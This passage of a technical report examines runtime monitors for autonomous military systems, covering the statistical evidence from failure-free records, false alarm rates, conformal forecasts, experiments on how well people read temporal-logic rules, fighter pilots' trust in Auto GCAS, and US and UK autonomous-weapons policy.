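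The transponder rule is the most promising because it resembles a rule DLR might write for a satellite receiver. The trace contains the necessary facts, the verdict does not depend on anyone's intentions, and the crew could respond by leaving the area or announcing their position by radio. The rule also runs on the aircraft, so it would work even if the Patriot battery had no contact with anyone.

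In contrast, a rule that the battery may fire only at objects classified as missiles would have failed because of the perception limit. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile, so a monitor would have needed other evidence to detect the error, such as the aircraft's flight plan or the track from another radar. The missing communications equipment made such evidence hard to obtain.

The network rule would have detected that this evidence was missing, but its recovery function could endanger people. Auto GCAS can make an aircraft climb away from danger, but a battery that holds its fire stays where it is, and its crew may be killed if the approaching object really is an anti-radiation missile. Switching off the radar might make the missile lose its target, but would leave the troops behind the battery without protection from a ballistic missile.

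## How much a monitoring record proves

Few monitored systems have been in service as long as Auto GCAS, and the developers of a new one may have no failures to report. But even if an aircraft completes 300 missions without leaving its boundary, its true failure rate may be as high as 1 per cent.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose every mission fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n missions all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is about 5 per cent. If the true failure rate were above 1 per cent, the chance of 300 missions all succeeding would be less than one in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

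Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives roughly 3/n, the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the choice of formula matters more. The rule gives 15 per cent for 20 trials, while Borghoff and colleagues report 16.1 per cent for no missions in 20 runs.

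Showing that failures are rare takes a very long record. Showing that a system fails at most once per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the example of a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. That fleet would need ten years to collect three million hours. It would need 10,000 years to show at most one failure per billion hours, the level that civil aviation requires of its most critical functions.

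A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. After one failure in 300 missions, the bound is 1.6 per cent, and the aircraft needs roughly 174 further missions without a failure to bring the bound back to 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure describes how surprising the record would be if the failure rate were above the bound, not the probability that the rate is below it. To state that probability, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which updates a belief held before the trials. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

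The starting belief is the weak point of the Bayesian approach, because few assessors can justify a complete probability distribution for an unknown failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". The method then searches all the distributions that fit these beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

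An assessor's starting belief has a large effect on how much a monitoring record proves. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives a formula for failure-free records. By that formula, an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent needs 83 failure-free missions to be 95 per cent confident that it is at most 1 per cent. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs about 325. A certifier who receives such a calculation should ask what evidence supports the starting figure.

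### When the record stops applying

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Suppose a team flies its 300 missions over ten days, 30 a day, and each day's wind determines whether the aircraft can stay within its boundary. The team has then tested only ten days' weather, and the upper bound on the share of days with failures is about 26 per cent.

A longer error-free run can reduce confidence in a monitor. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt that a monitor's successive decisions are independent. As error-free decisions accumulated, the worst-case confidence that the monitor errs in at most 1 per cent of decisions rose at first, then fell towards zero. The pessimistic explanation for an extremely long error-free run is that conditions stayed easy throughout, in which case the run is little evidence of how the monitor performs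 when conditions change.

New software breaks the assumptions more directly, and Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates. If the 300 missions are spread evenly over six software versions, the current version has only 50, and its bound is about 6 per cent. The X-62A's test flights are an extreme case because engineers changed so much of its software in the same period. A system that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to count missions for. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also raises this problem and calls for field records that list each failure with the hours of use, the environment and the software version, so that analysts can detect such changes.

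When only the surroundings change, part of the old record may still count as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones, and additional winter driving contributes less and less. An armed force usually moves from a training range to somewhere harder, so it has little reason to believe that the new place is no worse.

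An enemy can deliberately make the trials unrepresentative. If a controller mishandles one situation in 1,000 and an enemy discovers which one, the enemy can create it on every mission. The failure rate then approaches 100 per cent, even though the software and terrain haven't changed. A bound on the failure rate calculated from peacetime missions doesn't cover this case, because it is valid only if situations arise by chance.

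### A simple monitor that may be perfect

Since operation alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates, Littlewood and Rushby combine operating data with proof. Their work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The main system contained about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it had to shut down the reactor (each such occasion is called a demand). A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down.

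It is tempting to multiply the failure probabilities of two such systems, but experiments have shown that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple system is *perfect*, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it operates. Applied to a controller and its monitor, the argument runs as follows:

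1. An accident requires the controller to fail and the monitor to miss the failure.
2. Provided its rule captures the danger, a perfect monitor misses nothing, so an accident also requires an imperfect monitor.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the controller.
4. Whether the monitor is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand does not make imperfection more likely, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

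If the controller fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is imperfect, the probability of an accident on a demand is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. This bound assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure, which is deliberately pessimistic, because a monitor with one obscure fault would still catch most failures. For a controller that operates continuously, the calculation uses failures per hour instead of failures per demand.

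The 1 per cent is a judgement about the monitor's design. Testing and formal proofs such as those for Copilot's C code can support it, but trials alone can't supply it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If a final test reveals a single fault, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers have to replace the monitor. The argument also doesn't suit learned monitors. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects the expectation that driving software based on machine learning could be free of faults, and the same reasoning applies to a monitor that uses a neural network to recognise enemy vehicles.

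Multiplying also requires the assessor's doubts about the controller and the monitor to be unrelated. A shared sensor, or a misunderstanding of the requirements by both development teams, could make both fail at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for such common causes and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for systems like Sizewell's. If the controller fails once in 1,000 demands, this probability soon becomes the largest part of the total as the monitor improves.

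| Chance that the monitor is imperfect | Bound without common causes | Bound with common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1.01 in 100,000 |

Once the monitor is reasonably good, further proofs about its code therefore achieve almost nothing, and the money is better spent on independent sensors. The bound also leaves out failures of the recovery function. If recovery fails once in every 100 times the monitor triggers it, that adds almost another 1 in 100,000 to the bound.

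### Perfect monitors with the wrong rule

Littlewood and Rushby judge a monitor's perfection against the properties its designers chose, not the dangers those properties are meant to detect. If the properties are poorly chosen, a perfect monitor can still miss a danger or intervene needlessly. They describe two incidents in which the monitored condition was a poor sign of the danger.

In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The fuel computer in charge was calculating correct pump commands but could not send them. A separate device was monitoring fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed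 among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of false alarms. They think engineers should take the monitored properties from the safety case, because software usually meets its detailed requirements and the mistake is often in the requirements.

In the other incident, a monitor intervened needlessly. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The specification for a monitor on board treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while.

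Littlewood and Rushby assess the risk of needless intervention separately because the monitor itself creates it. If a needless intervention can be catastrophic, they want very strong evidence against it, such as evidence that the monitor has only a one-in-a-million probability of being imperfect in this respect. If the intervention merely sends the crew to a checklist, a much weaker claim is enough. The same monitor could therefore be acceptable as a warning light but not as an automatic override.

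### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with a high detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an aircraft has one unsafe episode per 1,000 flight hours, and its monitor detects 99 per cent of these episodes but raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours, the operator can expect 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of the alarms (0.99 / 10.99) are real.

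| Unsafe episodes | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 100 hours | 9% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours | 50% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 10,000 hours | 91% |
| 1 per 10 hours | 1 per 100 hours | 91% |

Even a monitor that detected every unsafe episode would raise the share in the first row only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. The last row resembles a test range where engineers constantly provoke unsafe episodes. Operators there would learn that alarms are nearly always justified, but in service most of the same monitor's alarms would be false. How people respond to frequent false alarms is a separate question that needs experiments.

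If the monitor intervenes by itself, the first row means ten needless interventions for every unsafe episode it detects. Automatic intervention is then worthwhile only if a needless intervention does less than about a tenth as much harm as an unsafe episode. An unnecessary return home from a routine patrol probably meets that condition, but a needless order to hold fire may not if it goes to an air defence battery under attack.

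### Forecasts with a statistical guarantee

An alarm at the moment of violation may come too late to prevent harm, as Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, point out, so researchers have developed monitors that forecast violations. A forecast can be wrong, and *conformal prediction* measures by how much. Like the anomaly detectors that Koutsoukos describes, it relies on a calibration set. For the boundary rule, it could work like this:

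1. A model predicts the aircraft's distance from the boundary five seconds ahead.
2. Engineers run the model on 99 recorded flights that they did not use to build it. They make one forecast per flight and note its error.
3. They sort the errors. For 90 per cent coverage they take the 90th smallest, which might be 25 metres.
4. In operation, the monitor assumes that the true distance may be up to 25 metres less than the forecast.

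If the model predicts a position 60 metres inside the boundary, the worst-case robustness is 35 metres and the flight continues. If it predicts 20 metres, the worst case is minus 5 metres. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a negative worst-case value to trigger a safety override.

The method guarantees that the true value lies within the stated range with a probability of at least 90 per cent, however poor the model is. A poor model produces a wider range and more needless interventions. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new flight could swap places with any calibration flight without changing the probabilities. The 2026 paper describes the guarantee as free of assumptions about the data distribution, which is true only of the distribution's shape. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal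 Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, note that real applications frequently violate exchangeability.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all flights. If 5 per cent of flights are dangerous, the forecasts could be wrong on every dangerous flight and still achieve 95 per cent coverage overall. The guarantee also covers only one forecast at a time. If a monitor makes ten forecasts during a flight, each with a 90 per cent chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 35 per cent. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) distinguishes calibration for a random moment from calibration for a whole episode, which is the kind a commander needs to judge whether an entire flight is safe.

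One of the two main ways to allow for a *distribution shift*, a difference between calibration and operating conditions, is to widen the range according to the largest shift researchers expect. If the shift can change the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, engineers calibrate for 95 per cent to be sure of 90, so they take the 95th smallest error in the example instead of the 90th. If the shift could be 10 points, they would have to calibrate for 100 per cent, and no finite range would be wide enough.

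Engineers can instead give more weight to the calibration flights that resemble the new conditions. If strong wind is twice as common in the area of operations as in the calibration set, each windy flight counts about twice as much. Wang and colleagues estimate such weights from limited data from the new setting and use them when learning temporal logic rules from examples. Weighting works only if the calibration set includes flights in every relevant condition and the model's errors in each condition stay the same. It cannot account for jamming that is missing from the calibration set, and an enemy has no reason to keep the shift within the limit that engineers assumed.

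### What would have happened without the intervention

A record of interventions is harder to interpret than a record of failures. If a monitor brakes and the vehicle stops safely, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad set out how investigators can judge each decision.

| Monitor's decision | Correct decision | Result | How investigators can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
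| Allow | Allow | Correct | They observe what happened next |
| Allow | Intervene | Missed danger | They observe what happened next |
| Intervene | Intervene | Justified | They reconstruct what would have happened |
| Intervene | Allow | Needless | They reconstruct what would have happened |

The reconstruction has to start from data logged before the intervention. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Terrosi and colleagues, who recorded simulated runs without a monitor and then replayed them with the monitor switched on. Schwall and colleagues used data from public roads to calculate the path a self-driving car would have taken and how other road users might have reacted. These results depend on the model used. In combat, the model would also have to predict how an enemy would have responded if the flight had continued without the intervention.

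The log also has to record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad imagine a monitor that makes about 900 billion decisions without an error and then makes one. If the log records whether the error was a missed danger or a needless intervention, their cautious assessor needs about ten trillion further clean decisions to regain the earlier confidence. That would take one vehicle more than 30,000 years at ten decisions a second. Without the error type, the same kind of calculation gives roughly a thousandth of that number of decisions, which is far too optimistic. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible type and using the worst.

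An assessor can use these judgements to estimate the benefit of the interventions. Suppose two types of aircraft each record 50 interventions in 10,000 hours. Reconstruction suggests that the first type would have left its boundary in 40 of those cases and the second in only 2. By this estimate, the first monitor prevented twenty times as many violations. For a complete comparison, the assessor also has to subtract any harm the interventions caused, such as abandoned missions.

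The number of interventions can also rise without any gain in safety. If engineers move the turn-back distance from 160 to 300 metres, the monitor will intervene more often, even if the shorter distance was already preventing every breach. A worse route planner will have the same effect. The saves attributed to Auto GCAS are more informative than a raw count because each depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed.

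Developers can avoid some of the guesswork by running the monitor without giving it control, as NASA did in the first 61 flights of its octocopter. The flight then continues as it would have without the monitor, and investigators can compare each recorded command with what happened. This works when the obstacles are virtual or a safety pilot can step in, although the pilot's intervention then has to be judged in the same way.

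## Experiments and surveys on the people who use monitors

A monitor is useful only if people use it properly. Before the flight, somebody has to confirm that the specification matches what the commander intended, a task researchers have tested in controlled experiments. During the flight, an operator has to decide whether to rely on the monitor's verdict, and the US Air Force has surveyed and interviewed fighter pilots about this decision.

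### Can people tell whether a rule says what they mean?

Supporters of temporal logic often argue that people can read a formula, unlike a neural network, and can therefore check what a machine will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this claim at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with funding from the US Department of Defense, in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). They examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim and found that no paper reported an experiment in which anyone but its own authors interpreted the specifications.

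Their own experiment had 62 adult participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. In a simple computer game, a robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without going near its opponents, who stood still. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting map and a specification in signal temporal logic, and had to choose one of three answers:

- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
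- invalid, because some plan satisfies the specification and loses;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy the specification.

For example, the invented specification "reach the flag within 30 steps and keep away from opponents for the first 20" is invalid. Most plans that satisfy it may win, but it also allows a plan in which an opponent catches the robot at step 25.

On average, participants answered 45 per cent correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a weapon, this mistake is more dangerous than rejecting a valid specification,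 because the reader approves a rule with a gap in it.

The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their errors. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A certifier should therefore give little weight to an expert's confidence about a specification.

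The participants were new to the task and had little at stake, and Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real robots. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and the researchers consider them simpler than the rules most mobile robots need.

### Working through examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve these results with a classroom teaching method. They asked 55 adults a similar question with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Two of the three groups had to draw three runs of the robot that satisfied a specification and won before they could call it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost before they could call it invalid. For one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any run that broke the specification.

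| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification only | 62% | 20 min |
| Drew runs without feedback | 66% | 36 min |
| Drew runs that a monitor checked | 67% | 40 min |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the monitor's feedback could still improve accuracy by up to about 16 percentage points. Even so, Hurley and colleagues consider an accuracy of 60 to 70 per cent unacceptable for most operational uses.

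Drawing winning runs may have focused participants on the wrong cases. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but missed that a run could follow it and still lose. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted its opponents to catch it, which is how a reviewer should read a specification. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose work involves finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers. In the armed forces, the legal officers who review rules of engagement would be natural candidates.

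Adding reviewers raises accuracy only gradually. If each reviewer is right 65 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 72 per cent of the time and a majority vote of nine 83 per cent. Reviewers who share a tendency to answer "valid" would do worse than these figures on faulty specifications.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

People trained in temporal logic still make basic mistakes with it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) and *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) studied people who already knew temporal logic. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) reused formulas from those studies. The mistakes these papers describe could easily occur in the rules for the example aircraft.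 In the last row, X means "at the next entry".

| Mistake | Formula for the aircraft | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that a formula applies throughout the trace although it lacks "always" | *release* → *current* | The monitor checks only the first entry |
| Assuming that in "p until q", p must stop when q becomes true | ¬*release* U *armed* | A reader thinks the aircraft has to release something as soon as it passes its arming check |
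| Overlooking earlier events | F(*release* ∧ X G ¬*release*), meant as "exactly one release" | Two or more releases also satisfy the rule |

The last formula has the same form as one that a trained participant wrote for a light that must come on exactly once. It requires a release with no other release after it. If the aircraft releases three stores, the third release meets that condition, so the monitor would never report the first two.

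Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* in which participants judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, partly because they had training and an easier question. But they too found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

### Choosing between examples

Prasad and colleagues, at Brown University, avoid asking people to judge a formula at all. Their tool, PICK, is meant for users who have a language model translate their English into a formal rule. It works in four steps:

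1. The model or another method produces several candidate rules.
2. The tool computes concrete examples on which the candidates disagree.
3. The user accepts or rejects each example.
4. The tool removes a candidate once two of the user's answers contradict it, and continues until one or none is left.

For the release rule, an example might be a release one second after the commander sends a revocation but before the aircraft receives it. A commander who knows no formal logic can say whether that should be allowed, and the answer determines which definition of "current" the engineer should use.

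Fifty people with no assumed knowledge of temporal logic used the tool on three problems and reached the correct formula in 56 per cent of attempts. People trained in the logic had reached 43 and 44 per cent in the two earlier studies. However, the comparison favours the tool, because the trained people had to write a formula themselves, while the tool's candidates always included a correct one. The tool also had a clear advantage on only one problem, which involved a light that must come on exactly once.

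The tests on access rules are a fairer comparison because every group had the same candidates. These rules set out who may do what with which resource, much like rules for releasing a weapon. Readers easily overlook people with two roles, such as a teaching assistant who is also a student.

| Access rule | Correct when people read the candidates | Correct when people judged examples |
|---|---|---|
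| Accounting documents | 40% | 66–70% |
| Grades | 46% | 66–68% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60–64% |

The ranges cover two versions of the tool, one that showed the candidates and one that hid them. The improvement was significant in both versions for the first rule, in one version for the second, and in neither for the third. People who judged examples were also two to four times as likely to reject every candidate. This failure is safer than choosing a slightly wrong rule, because the user knows that something needs attention. In a separate test on text patterns, one problem had no correct candidate. Of those who read the list, 26 per cent dealt with it correctly, compared with 66 to 70 per cent of those who judged examples.

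Other researchers have also found that people without training can use temporal logic for limited tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants wrote formal queries to find particular behaviour by a simulated car, and generally did well. However, some ignored the constraints in a query, and safety rules consist largely of constraints. Finding an example of a behaviour is also easier than ruling out all bad behaviour, as participants had to do in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments.

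Several other tools are promising but have less evidence behind them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a debugger that generates an example signal for any STL formula. Its developers report, from their own experience only, that it is useful even for people with a background in logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends timeline pictures for developers who are not experts in the logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for learning a rule from labelled traces and answers to plain questions, but leaves a user study to future work. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) does include a user study, along with an expert audit, and concludes that precise feedback makes the result much less dependent on how well a language model translates.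 It also distinguishes translating a requirement accurately from matching the user's intent, because the English requirement may itself be wrong.

### What fighter pilots say about their monitor

Pilots who fly with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System have to decide, without reading its specification, whether to trust a monitor that can take control of the aircraft close to the ground. The Air Force has studied engineers, test pilots and operational pilots.

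Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust depended on several conditions, including these:

- The algorithm had to be free of nuisance activations.
- The automatic climb had to resemble what a pilot would do.
- Training had to demonstrate and verify that the system was reliable.

The first condition implies that nuisance activations would reduce trust. The second is harder to meet on an uncrewed aircraft because the operator cannot feel the manoeuvre and may not have a preferred way of flying it.

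Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) interviewed engineers who developed the system. They concluded that close agreement between engineers and test pilots contributed to its success, and that its design and testing promoted *trust calibration*, matching trust to what the system can do. These conclusions partly reflect the developers' view of their own work.

After the Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS in 2014, researchers studied pilots who used it in regular service. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, they visited bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and sent out a large survey. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) describes the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. The researchers asked pilots how their opinions of the system had developed, how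 well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it, and whether it had changed how they flew.

Hickey used the technology acceptance model to analyse survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, collected shortly after the introduction. In its basic form, the model explains people's willingness to use a technology by how useful and easy to use they find it.

The survey's timing limits its usefulness to a commander. Saves are so rare that few if any of the 142 pilots can have experienced one when they answered, so their trust must have come mainly from training, reputation and routine flights. Test pilots had more direct experience, but they provoked activations deliberately. Their trust may not carry over to a squadron, where justified activations are much rarer.

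High trust is also not a good result by itself. A pilot who expects the system to prevent every collision may fly lower or pay less attention to the ground, and would be in greater danger when the system stops working because satellite navigation has failed. To detect these changes in behaviour, the Air Force would have to compare pilots' answers with flight data, such as how low they fly with the system on and off, and how often they override it.

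### Alarms, time pressure and faulty advice

The test pilots' wish for a system without nuisance activations is consistent with the arithmetic of false alarms, but a stated preference does not show how false alarms affect behaviour. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the false alarm rate and record how often operators respond, how quickly, and whether they switch the monitor off. Prasad and colleagues point to security and medical alerts, which people end up confirming without really judging them. A supervisor who sees an authorisation request 50 times a day could start to do the same.

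Time pressure makes errors harder to detect. Borghoff and colleagues summarise two recent experiments on AI advice. In the first, which Borghoff co-authored (Nitzl and colleagues, 2025), military intelligence analysts under time pressure made better assessments with help from AI, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The help did not make them more confident in the underlying sources, and it was of limited use when information was ambiguous or contradictory. In the second, Hermanns and Teubner (2026) found that people under time pressure relied more on mental shortcuts and were worse at distinguishing correct AI answers from faulty ones, especially when the task was complex or the AI gave unreliable advice.

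These results are compatible, because fast help improves decisions when the advice is sound, but hurried people are less likely to notice when it isn't. If the same holds for monitors, an operator can benefit from a verdict based on good data but will often fail to notice when a verdict is based on a forged radar report. Neither experiment used a runtime monitor, and a verdict may affect people differently from an AI's advice. Operators can question a verdict more easily if the display includes the measurement behind it, but they may also question it less because it comes from an exact rule. How operators respond to verdicts matters most when they have to decide quickly, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

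### From understanding to a better decision

These studies measured comprehension, stated trust and the quality of assessments, but a commander needs to make better decisions about when the aircraft is suitable to send. Someone can understand a rule and still ignore its alarm, or trust a verdict and still reject the response it triggers. In NASA's octocopter trials, for example, the ground operator confirmed the monitor's low-battery reading, but the pilot stopped the automatic landing.

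None of these experiments gave commanders a monitor's verdicts or margins and then measured their decisions. Borghoff and colleagues plan to replace their scripted supervisor with people at a console and measure their workload and how long they take to authorise a mission. The results would help designers set the time limits in the swarm's rules, but authorisation time doesn't show whether the decision was right.

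In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give officers the same simulated missions with different displays, one with a plain status light and the other with the details behind each verdict. Some missions would contain a hidden problem, such as an outdated boundary or two reports that came from the same sensor. The researchers would count both the unsuitable missions officers launched and the suitable ones they cancelled, because a display that made officers cancel everything would otherwise look safe. They would need about 150 independent decisions per display to reliably detect an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent correct, and more decisions if each officer made several.

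### What a display should contain

Until such tests exist, designers have to rely on comprehension experiments and on what is known about the weaknesses of monitors. The following comparison is a proposal for the example aircraft four seconds into its flight towards the boundary.

| Information | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Boundary | Stay inside area B, map loaded at 06:10 |
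| Verdict | Green light | No breach so far, monitor running |
| Evidence | None | Satellite and inertial positions agree within 8 m, data 0.2 s old |
| Margin | 280 m | 4 s until a turn can no longer keep the aircraft inside |
| Not checked | None | Other aircraft, people below, wind above 10 m/s |

The choice of margin matters most to an operator who may have to intervene. The aircraft is 280 metres from the boundary and needs 160 metres to turn, so the turn must begin within 120 metres, or four seconds at its current speed. A display that showed only the distance to the boundary would still show a positive margin after it was too late to turn.

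The evidence line should give the age of the oldest data behind the verdict. The time stamps in the Guarded Swarms simulation would have hidden that age from a supervisor. For a target, the line might read "armoured vehicle, according to one image classifier, no second source". The operator can then see that the verdict depends entirely on the classifier and ask for another look if there is time.

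A plain-English version of the rule is probably not enough, since English did not improve accuracy in Siu and colleagues' experiment. Before the mission, the commander could also see one trace that the rule barely permits and one that it barely forbids. Hurley and colleagues suggest finding such traces automatically by searching for low robustness. Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is right, because a question about a single one invites the answer "yes". An engineer could show the commander two versions of the release rule and an example on which they differ.

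More information takes longer to read, so the commander and the operator need different displays. The commander may have an hour to study borderline cases, earlier margins and the conditions of past flights, while the operator may have only the four seconds in the table. A sensible display for the operator would show the details of the rule closest to violation and let the operator open the others in one step. Prasad and colleagues apply a similar principle by asking users only a few questions, each chosen to have a large effect.

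The list of what the monitor did not check could be endless, since no rule covers every danger. Engineers can limit it by drawing it from the assurance case, which should already identify the hazards the developers considered. The commander's display should show any hazard on that list that lacks a working monitor, and any assumption that nobody has confirmed for this mission.

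## Official requirements and audits

Armed forces already require that autonomous weapons stay within limits and that people can detect and stop unintended behaviour. Most provisions relevant to monitoring state such an aim and let the developer choose the method, which may be a runtime monitor. Much therefore depends on the officials who oversee each project. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects.

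### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that any decision to use force remains subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the commander and the operator.

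The provision closest to runtime verification concerns time and place. A weapon has to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. In the notation used for the example aircraft, the rule is roughly

G(*engage* → (*inside area* ∧ *within time*)),

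with stopping or asking as the recovery function. A weapon can obey this only if something compares its clock and position with the limits while it is operating, so the directive implies run-time assurance without using the term. The provision does not ask for a separate monitor or a proof. A developer could put the check in the same program that selects the targets, where one fault might disable both.

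The directive also requires new tests when developers change a weapon after its initial operational testing, to confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features. This addresses the problem that a failure-free record from an older software version may not apply to the new one. Monitor logs can add to these tests by showing when the weather or the enemy's tactics are outside the tested conditions.

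The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left the 2023 directive in force. In June, a Bloomberg News article carried by NDTV described the directive's requirements as current policy and reported that a new presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. The following month, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions and said there was no agreement on what they mean. The 90 days ended in September, so developers should check whether a new edition has replaced the 2023 text before relying on it.

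### Principles, airworthiness and weapons reviews

The Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy mentions monitoring more directly. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, lists "real-time monitoring" of the technology among them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets are a memo, not a department instruction, although project staff understood them to be important. The department's 2023 AI strategy also incorporated the principles of a GAO accountability framework that covers continuous monitoring. US policy therefore advises monitoring for AI in general, but a dashboard of average accuracy might satisfy it.

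The British Ministry of Defence applies its AI principles to individual projects through JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive published in November 2024. The reliability principle requires a system to perform within acceptable limits, which must be reviewed and tested regularly, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new setting. A live monitor would help to meet this principle, but a yearly test might too. If a sensor deteriorates two weeks after a yearly test, the next test will reveal it 50 weeks later, whereas a monitor could raise an alarm on the first affected flight.

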